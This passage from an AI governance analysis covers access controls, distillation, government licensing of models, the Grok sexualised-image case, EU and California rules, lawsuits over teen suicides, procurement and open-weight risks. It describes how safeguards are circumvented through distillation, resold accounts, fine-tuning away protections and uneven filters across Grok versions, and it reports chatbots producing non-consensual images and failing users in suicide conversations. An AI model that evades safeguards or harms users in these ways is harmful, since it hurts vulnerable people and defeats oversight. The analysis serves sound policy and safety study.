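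Filters also cost money to run. In January, Amodei said Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers made up close to 5% of the total cost of running some models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks—and How Anthropic Is Stopping Them* (2026). A company under pressure from cheaper rivals would be tempted to drop the filters to save that money.

It is also unclear how much danger the June withdrawal averted. Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. If they are right, the order kept hundreds of millions of people from using Fable without taking much away from attackers.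 The government may have had other evidence, but it has not published any. It might also reasonably have worried that if researchers could find one gap so soon, someone else would find a worse one.

### Copies, resold accounts and rival models

People can get a model's abilities without getting past its filters. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of requests, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. The developer never obtains the original weights, but its model ends up with different weights that produce similar answers. The original provider's filters and account rules don't apply to this copy, so people can use it for things the provider would have blocked.

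On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that in talks in July, before the advisory, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The two sides could agree that distillation happens on a large scale and still disagree about how much it matters. Settling that would require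 comparing similar models trained with and without the copied answers.

Fable has a classifier for distillation, the training of another model on its outputs. The classifier sends suspicious requests to Opus 4.8 so that the copier learns from a weaker model. Distillation is hard to detect because a question asked to collect training data can look exactly like one from a human student. The provider has to rely on the volume and patterns of requests, but a copier can spread them over many accounts.

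Unapproved users can also gain access through a provider's customers or suppliers. In spring 2026 Anthropic was investigating reports that outsiders had reached Mythos through a supplier's systems, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre listed illicitly resold access to models among the tools behind a rise in attacks, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Someone who buys a resold account avoids the identity check and any ban on their own account. Resale weakens controls on who can use a model more than controls on its outputs, because the provider can still filter each request and close the account.

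Restricting access to a model works only until a rival releases an equally capable one. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites two CAISI assessments of Chinese open-weight models. In May, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models. In July, it found GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. If hacking ability lags by the same six to eight months, restricting Mythos in April gave defenders until between October and December to prepare for attackers downloading an equally capable model. The lag could be shorter, since Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard in July.

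Several months is useful for companies that can repair their software quickly, but much less useful for a hospital or water company that takes years to replace old systems.

### Who decides who gets access

Anyone who can grant or deny people access to a model has power over them. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, this would damage economies that rely on American AI and the AI companies themselves.

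Critics in the United States argue that the government has acquired this power without a law. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, called the supposedly voluntary testing scheme a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues the same at greater length. Ten days after the June executive order, which disclaimed any licensing, the government took Anthropic's models out of service. Two weeks later, OpenAI showed officials its new model, accepted their list of customers and waited for clearance. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that fell out with the government, though it called its own cooperation voluntary (Fortune, 2026).

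The pattern fits the word "licensing" well, though it rests on two launches within a month. Outsiders cannot tell how often the government has done the same since, because the framework it completed in August is secret. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) adds that outsiders do not know whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter a great deal to Britain's institute, which depends on the companies' cooperation.

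Conner mainly fears favouritism. The administration could let one political party's national committee use a new model before an election and refuse the other, or hold up a company that competes with one the president's family had invested in. It could also secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. These abuses are hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, and it has not explained why it acted against Anthropic alone.

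Most of the critics accept that the government should have some power to stop a release. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional vote to overturn the decision. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law.

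Company decisions raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic gave some of the world's largest technology firms first access to Mythos. That was sensible if the aim was to protect as many users as possible, since so many people depend on those firms' software. But it also gave the firms a head start over smaller competitors, who had no way to appeal.

### Access for researchers

Access controls can also prevent outsiders from checking a model. At launch, Fable passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a scientist testing Fable's knowledge of viruses would mostly have been testing Opus. Anthropic also initially hid from users some of its safeguards against distillation. It made them visible after developers complained, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*. Until then, a researcher who sent thousands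 of test questions could have triggered them without knowing.

Researchers who look for dangerous behaviour also risk losing their accounts, because their requests resemble an attacker's. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that this risk discourages good-faith research. It proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow agreed rules, and that independent reviewers decide who qualifies.

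Supporters of access controls reply that developers can give researchers different levels of access. Someone measuring how often a chatbot misstates election deadlines needs only the public version and permission to ask many questions. Someone testing whether a model would help with a cyberattack needs a version without filters. A researcher looking for the source of deception may need to inspect the model's internal calculations or fine-tune a copy. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need this deeper access, and that companies can provide it without handing over the weights. An auditor could work on the company's premises, for example, or send code to run on its servers.

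Anthropic planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version of Fable without the biology and chemistry filters, and it opened a programme for reporting ways to bypass its cyber safeguards. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are meant to have access like an employee's.

Graded access answers the objection only if the company does not control every grade. A developer that picks its own researchers can leave out the ones most likely to embarrass it, and those it admits may soften their findings to be invited back. The EU avoids this problem by letting the Commission appoint experts and demand access for them, but only for its own investigations, so university researchers still have to ask the developer.

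## Banned outputs, liability and government purchasing

A government can also specify the result it wants and let the developer work out how to achieve it. It can ban an output, make the developer pay damages when an output hurts someone, or refuse to buy models that behave in ways it dislikes. All three work through the developer's incentives, so the developer will change the model only when doing so costs less than the fine, the damages or the lost contract.

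### The Grok image case

In late December 2025, people on X found that Grok would edit photographs of real people on request, for instance to put them in bikinis or undress them. The requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

The New York Times (2026) estimated conservatively that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total for men, women and children at about 3 million. The Center used software to classify 20,000 of some 4.6 million images and found 101 that were sexualised and probably showed children, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone makes anything from 19,000 to 28,000 plausible, and the software may have misjudged ages.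 These estimates therefore don't support the claim in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

xAI's first response was commercial. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers but left it free in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Three days later Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X. By 15 January X had told Ofcom (2026) and the public that it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. DW reports that the new limits covered paying users too, and that X blocked pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where they are illegal.

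The best measurements come from the Paris non-profit AI Forensics. Its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of 20,000 sampled images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. Its follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the share was below 10% on 13 and 14 January. Limiting the feature to subscribers would reduce the number of images, but it would lower this share only if subscribers made different requests from everyone else. The large fall therefore suggests that xAI had added safeguards, although people may also have been asking for different things by then.

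The safeguards did not reach every version of Grok. Matthews (2026) reports that staff at *The Verge* could still get Grok to undress people in photographs on 15 January, and that an AI Forensics researcher could produce realistic nudity on Grok's website that Grok on X would not make. The difference suggests xAI had changed the filters on X and not the weights. Reuters also found that Grok still made sexualised pictures when users told it the subject had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

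British law did not let Ofcom investigate the making of images in the standalone service, but xAI, now called SpaceXAI, restricted that service after Ofcom contacted it. Ofcom reported that by October the company had also stopped people with British IP addresses from viewing or generating pornography there. The company did more than Ofcom could have ordered, perhaps because it feared new legislation or a harsher result in the case against X. But a block on British IP addresses only prevents abuse by people in Britain.

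Formal decisions have taken much longer. By October Ofcom had finished gathering evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law. The European Commission opened its own case in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and had not decided it by early December. That law requires X to assess the risks of its service, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

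Musk accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). That objection has some force against broad rules on offensive content, but much less against a rule that stops a company from producing sexual pictures of real people without their consent.

### The EU ban

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not ban such tools, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince* reports that Virkkunen initially considered existing law sufficient. In mid-January, while the Grok case was in the news, the European Parliament announced that it would seek a ban, Eunews reported. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

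The final text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A company may not offer a system in the EU that is intended to generate such material. It also may not offer a general system there if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the design and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Organisations may not use any system to make this material. The AI Act does not count people acting privately as "deployers", so criminal law has to deal with most individual abusers.

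The law leaves the choice of safeguards to the company. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the legislature's explanation of the text, suggests cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, adding prompts and filters, or restricting use. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance that the model produces it. In practice, a company will need behavioural tests to show that its safeguards work, but the law sets no pass mark, so a company that blocks 99% of attempts cannot tell from the text whether it has done enough.

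Much of what Grok produced in January may be outside the ban. The recitals limit intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and they exclude partial nudity that does not reveal these. One of the pictures behind the outcry showed Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. A regulator probably could not use the ban against a system that produces only pictures like that, although X now blocks them in some countries.

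The narrow definition reduces the risk of over-blocking. The recitals also exclude cartoons, medical images and apps for trying on clothes, as long as they expose no intimate parts or the person consents. But a filter cannot detect consent from a photograph, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so developers of general chatbots will probably refuse all sexual edits of real people, even for the few users who want such pictures of themselves. That seems a fairly small loss compared with the harm to people who did not consent.

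Open-weight models are a harder case because users can remove the safeguards. Before the text was final, AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that developers who take proper precautions should not be liable when someone else gets round them. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, wanted the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models. Under the recitals, a developer must respond to known misuse, but only with measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. For weights that users have already downloaded, that may mean little more than fixing the next version.

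Shultz and colleagues also show why lawmakers wanted to act on the tools. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in sexual deepfakes or linked to such images. Manipulated pictures of only eight were online at the time, while 22 appeared on pages that advertised an undressing tool next to their biography or portrait. Removal rules help only after a victim finds the picture, and by then someone may have copied it.

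Enforcement has started slowly. On the day the ban began, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The one no longer online there was subject to Estonian law. Together the ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, including over 6 million from the EU. UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators to enforce the Act.

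One day is too short to judge a ban, but the result fits a pattern in which a threat can change the behavior of a large company like xAI, which has revenue, staff and a reputation in Europe, while an anonymous site abroad can ignore a fine. The Commission is also pressing the companies that lead users to these tools, and on the first day it sent questions to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

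### California's rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires some chatbot behavior as well as banning some outputs. It covers chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user, and exempts customer service bots and some others. If a reasonable person might think they are talking to a human, the operator must make clear that the chatbot is not human. The operator must also have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish it. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

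The law adds requirements when the operator knows a user is a child. At least every three hours, the chatbot must remind the child to take a break and that it is not human. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

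An operator can add the reminders to the app in an afternoon without changing the weights, and anyone with a test account and enough time can check them. The suicide procedure is much harder to check. In a RAND study published in August 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated for risk, repeating each question 100 times per chatbot. None of the chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions, but they did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. A chatbot like that might pass a simple check for crisis referrals and still fail many users whose messages are ambiguous.

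SB 243 sets no maximum failure rate. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. That number will be hard to interpret because it rises both when a chatbot gets better at recognising distress and when more distressed people use it. The report would be more useful if it also included the number of users who needed a referral and did not get one, which operators could estimate by having clinicians read a sample of conversations.

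Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the same day. AB 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom objected that this could amount to a complete ban for minors. His objection is plausible, since no developer can show that a language model is incapable of giving a bad answer.

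### How a lawsuit reaches a model's design

Bans and conduct rules depend on a regulator or a legislature anticipating the harm. Liability lets the injured person start the process afterwards. In a negligence claim, the family of an injured child would have to prove that the company owed the child a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the injury. American judges often describe carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A company is negligent if it omitted a precaution for which

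B < P · L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss.

A design defect claim concerns the product rather than the company's conduct. In many American states, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For a chatbot, the alternative could be different training, a filter, an age check or a rule that ends certain conversations. A court may treat the company's failure to adopt any of these as the defect, but the company is free to choose among them afterwards.

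Suppose the invented dosing chatbot injures five children a year, at an average loss of €100,000 per child, and a €200,000 repair would prevent this. The expected harm is €500,000 a year, so the company is negligent if it does not make the repair. But the amount it can expect to pay depends on how many families sue and win. If one in ten sues and half of those succeed, it pays an average of only €25,000 a year and saves money by leaving the fault in place. If six in ten sue and 80% of those succeed, it pays an average of €240,000, and the repair pays for itself within a year. Liability can therefore change a model only if injured people find out what hurt them, can afford to sue and can prove their case.

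### The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, because users have a right to receive speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared to treat the model's output as speech at that stage. She also accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction may be hard to apply, because a language model's output depends largely on how its developer trained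 it.

The ruling was preliminary. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and others from families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no jury will decide whether the design was defective. Because the companies did not disclose the terms, other developers cannot tell what a similar failure might cost them.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, sued OpenAI in California. They later alleged that before his death OpenAI had weakened its published rules by replacing an instruction to refuse such conversations with one to continue them. If a court accepts that reading, the rules would become evidence of a design choice, and publishing them would have helped the plaintiffs in a way that a list of the web domains used for training could not.

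OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. By then, seven more families and users had sued. Cases like these are hard to prove because a young person's suicide usually has several causes, and courts have often treated it as an independent act for which others are not liable.

The companies changed their products several times while the suits were under way.

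| Date | Pressure on the company | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | On the same day, Character.AI announces crisis pop-ups and changes to its models for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Within days, it announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
| August to September 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI admits that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and launches parental controls five weeks after the suit |
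| September to November 2025 | A federal inquiry, SB 243 and a bill in the Senate to keep minors off companion chatbots | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s |

The timing suggests that the suits sped up some of these changes, especially OpenAI's parental controls, which the company announced a week after the Raines sued. But dates alone can't show that the courts caused the changes, because legislation and bad press encouraged them too. Character.AI must have prepared its first changes before Garcia filed, and every suit brought publicity that could have been enough to make the company act. The strongest measure, ending open-ended chat for minors, came two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243 and one day after senators introduced their bill.

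OpenAI also changed how the model answers. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. A new version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI both wrote the standard and ran the test. It chose conversations in which earlier models had done badly, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower than 9%. But OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. That is over a million people a week, so even a small failure rate would affect many of them.

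AI companies replace models faster than lawsuits are resolved. Nearly two years passed between Setzer's death and the settlement, and by then Character.AI had replaced the model he had talked to. A judgment about an old model can still deter similar mistakes in a new one if it explains what was wrong with the design. A confidential settlement gives other companies far less guidance.

### Europe's new product liability rules

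The EU is about to make some of these claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm.

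The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the company does not comply. The family of a child who received an unsafe dose could ask for the chatbot's test results and logs, which no public training-data summary would contain. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company also remains responsible for defects caused by later updates under its control.

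It is less clear whether bad advice from a chatbot counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's recitals likewise exclude information as such. A developer could argue that a dose in a chatbot's answer is information too. The family could reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake, whereas the software itself produced the dose. That reply seems stronger, because the chatbot is made to produce answers, but courts will have to decide.

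The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would usually not be liable, while a company that builds the same model into a paid dosing service could be liable for the whole product. This places liability on whoever controls the finished service, which gives the company a reason to test a free model before relying on it.

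### Buying ideologically neutral models

A government that buys a lot of software can influence models through its contracts, without regulating anyone else. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when someone asks for facts. It must also be ideologically neutral, and its developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models must not favor.

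In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and to get enough information from suppliers to judge compliance. At a minimum, suppliers must provide their acceptable use policy, documentation of the model and a way for users to report bad answers. For some purchases agencies can also ask about system prompts, post-training and tests for bias. The guidance advises against demanding the weights. A supplier that breaks the terms can lose the contract, and the order directs agencies to make it pay for removing the model.

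The guidance contains no standard test and no pass mark, so two agencies could judge the same model differently. Developers have published their own tests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes a test using 1,350 pairs of requests, with each pair asking for the same help from opposing political positions. An AI judge rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed on 94% of the pairs, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI had published a similar test a month earlier. The order may have encouraged this work, but both companies were already trying to reduce political bias before it. Neither test compares models trained before and after the order to measure its effect.

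Critics fear political control of outputs. A company that sells the same model to everyone may change every customer's answers to please one buyer, and the order's example of bias comes from one side of American politics. The order is much weaker than China's content rules, because an American developer can decline federal contracts and keep its other customers. The order also lets a developer disclose a judgment instead of removing it. But no authoritative source can settle disputes over what is "neutral", so an administration could favour suppliers whose answers it likes.

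### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A buyer can also want a model to refuse less. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for American national security agencies that were less likely to refuse work with classified material. This is fairly direct evidence that purchasing can change behaviour, because Anthropic built the models in response to those customers' feedback. The following month the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million and gave similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI.

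The two sides then disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic sought assurances that nobody would use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Congress had created the power to make such designations mainly to keep out suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on government systems.

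In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

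The rulings conflict in their effect on Anthropic, but the courts considered somewhat different questions. The California court looked at why the government had punished the company, while the appeals court accepted that the government had a security reason for acting under the other law. The government's concern has some basis, because a provider that can repair a hosted model overnight could also restrict it during a military operation. But any supplier that keeps control of its model could do the same, so the argument does not explain why Anthropic was a greater risk than its competitors.

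OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal in February. OpenAI said that the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and that it would keep running its own safeguards. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted some of the limits from OpenAI that it had rejected from Anthropic. Developers who want to keep a restriction that the government dislikes can now lose not only the contract but also, if they receive a supply-chain designation, business with the government's other contractors.

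## Open release compared with the other approaches

One of the government's arguments against Anthropic was that the company could still influence its models after selling access to them. An open-weight model running on the Pentagon's own computers would not raise that concern, because its developer could not change its answers or switch it off. But the developer would also have no technical way to enforce a limit on surveillance or repair a fault in the Pentagon's copy.

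### What changes when the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights or a summary of its training data does not change how the model answers on the day of release. The summary gives people information about the model, but anyone who downloads the weights can alter their own copy of θ and choose their own prompts and filters c.

The developer has no control over those copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that developers cannot see what people use the copies for, trace abuse to its source or withdraw the files. People with the weights can remove the safeguards trained into them, and even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken those safeguards by accident.

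Repairs also spread more slowly. Suppose the company with the dosing chatbot cuts its error rate from 2% to 1%. If it hosts the model, every user gets the improvement at once. If hospitals run downloaded copies, each hospital has to install the new version, and those that fine-tuned the old one have to repeat that work. If 60% of questions go to the new version, the overall error rate is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 2% = 1.4%

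and it could stay there, because the company cannot make the other hospitals switch.

Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues think the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups. But one such group can publish an altered copy for anyone to download. Open release also weakens rules that require labels on AI-generated content. A company that hosts a model can add a hidden watermark to every picture it generates, but someone with a private copy can leave it out.

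### Which instruments still work

| Instrument | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | The developer can still repair faults it finds later | The developer has one chance to repair the files people will download | The same, but outsiders can also search the data for causes |
| Filtering of pre-training data | Works, but outsiders have to trust the developer's account of it | Survives release; outsiders can test for gaps | Survives release; outsiders can also search the data for what the filter missed |
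| System prompts, filters and monitoring | The developer controls them | Whoever runs the copy controls them | The same |
| Licence or terms of use | The developer can close an account | The developer has to discover the breach and sue | The same |
| Duties on hosts and deployers | Fall mostly on the developer | Reach companies that offer the model, but miss private copies | The same, though deployers know more about the model |
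| Liability | The developer usually controls the finished service | Unsettled if someone else altered the model | The same, though training records may help to show the cause |
| Purchasing terms | The buyer can require the developer to fix faults | The buyer can keep one version and hire anyone to change it | The buyer can also have the training data checked |

The last two columns are very similar. Publishing the data and code makes it easier to find the cause of a fault, but it gives nobody more control over copies of the weights.

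Tests before an open release have to cover modified versions of the model as well as the one the developer intends to publish. Tse and colleagues want testers to fine-tune the model themselves and test the most dangerous version a well-resourced group could make from it. Testing only the finished model with its safeguards on shows a regulator how it behaves for users who leave the safeguards alone, but not for users who remove them.

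Licences are a weak control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that people in China allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes, although Meta's terms prohibited this. Tse and colleagues add that the original restrictions often disappear when someone alters a model and uploads the result.

Placing duties on the businesses that host models is more promising. Many people get open models from a few websites, such as Hugging Face, or pay a company to run them. These businesses can check customers' identities, look for misuse and take down altered copies, but they can do nothing about files already saved elsewhere.

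Companies that build products on open models can add their own safeguards. DoorDash, an American delivery company, told congressional investigators that it treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and surrounds the model with overlapping guardrails (Uren, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, 2026). A law could require every deployer to do something similar. Tools for this are also improving. On 1 December 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA released a free set of tests and training methods for finding and reducing risks in models (Infosecurity Magazine, *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, 2026). A public ranking that uses the same risk definitions tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests, so a model that refuses everything should not rank high.

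Liability depends on finding someone to sue. The company behind a paid service is easy to find, but Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone deliberately alters a model to do harm. Similarly, a government agency can set the same maximum error rate in a contract whether the supplier uses an open or a closed model, but if the agency's own staff download a free model, no supplier is bound by the limit.

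### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A safeguard added late in training leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights, where someone may be able to recover it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material. They tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and leave everything else intact.

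The filter had two stages. A program searched every document for words from a list of technical terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of these words to need a closer look. A small language model then judged whether the others were dangerous or ordinary biology. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the models.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the original text and the others on filtered versions. For the strictest version, they skipped the second stage of filtering and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training.

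The researchers tested what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they first removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also created a harder version in which the model could not compare the answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

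The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text to try to teach them the missing material. The filtering remained effective after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as existing methods applied after pre-training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those methods but did not teach the filtered models the missing material.

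This is strong evidence that filtering lasts longer than the alternatives, but it doesn't show that filtering is permanent. The fine-tuning text was about 0.06% as large as the pre-training text, and a determined group could use much more. The models were also small, and the questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need.

Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding a post-training safeguard helped, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages. The researchers note that a person who can find the right passage may not gain much from the model. For hosted models, they suggest using this weakness by letting only trusted users connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive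 material.

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues cited several studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning far better than models patched after training. They consider filtering one of the most durable defences available, but say researchers still don't know which training content produces which abilities. Developers might eventually be able to confine a dangerous ability to a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the release, but so far researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

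Filtering works best for knowledge that few people need. A developer could not fix the dosing chatbot by removing text about medicines, and a model trained without text about software flaws would be of little use to the people who repair them.

Data filtering would be easier to check if developers published their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. With the dataset, outsiders could search for dangerous documents that the filter had missed.

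### Exemptions in Europe, an exclusion in the United States

The EU AI Act exempts developers from preparing the technical documentation required by Article 53 if they publish the weights of a general-purpose model and let anyone use, change and share it. They still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. According to *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the exemption does not cover models that the developer makes money from. The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk, whose developers have the same duties whether or not the weights are open.

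The documentation that open developers can skip includes their test methods and results, so the exemption removes one of the few Article 53 duties that concern behaviour. The EU can defend this by pointing out that anyone can download an open model and test it. But somebody has to pay for those tests, and an obscure model may attract no testers.

A developer can also qualify without publishing its training data or code. Singapore's framework for generative AI, by contrast, asks developers of open-source models to provide everything needed to retrain them from scratch. The EU places duties on some people who alter models. Tse and colleagues explain that a company becomes the provider of a model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

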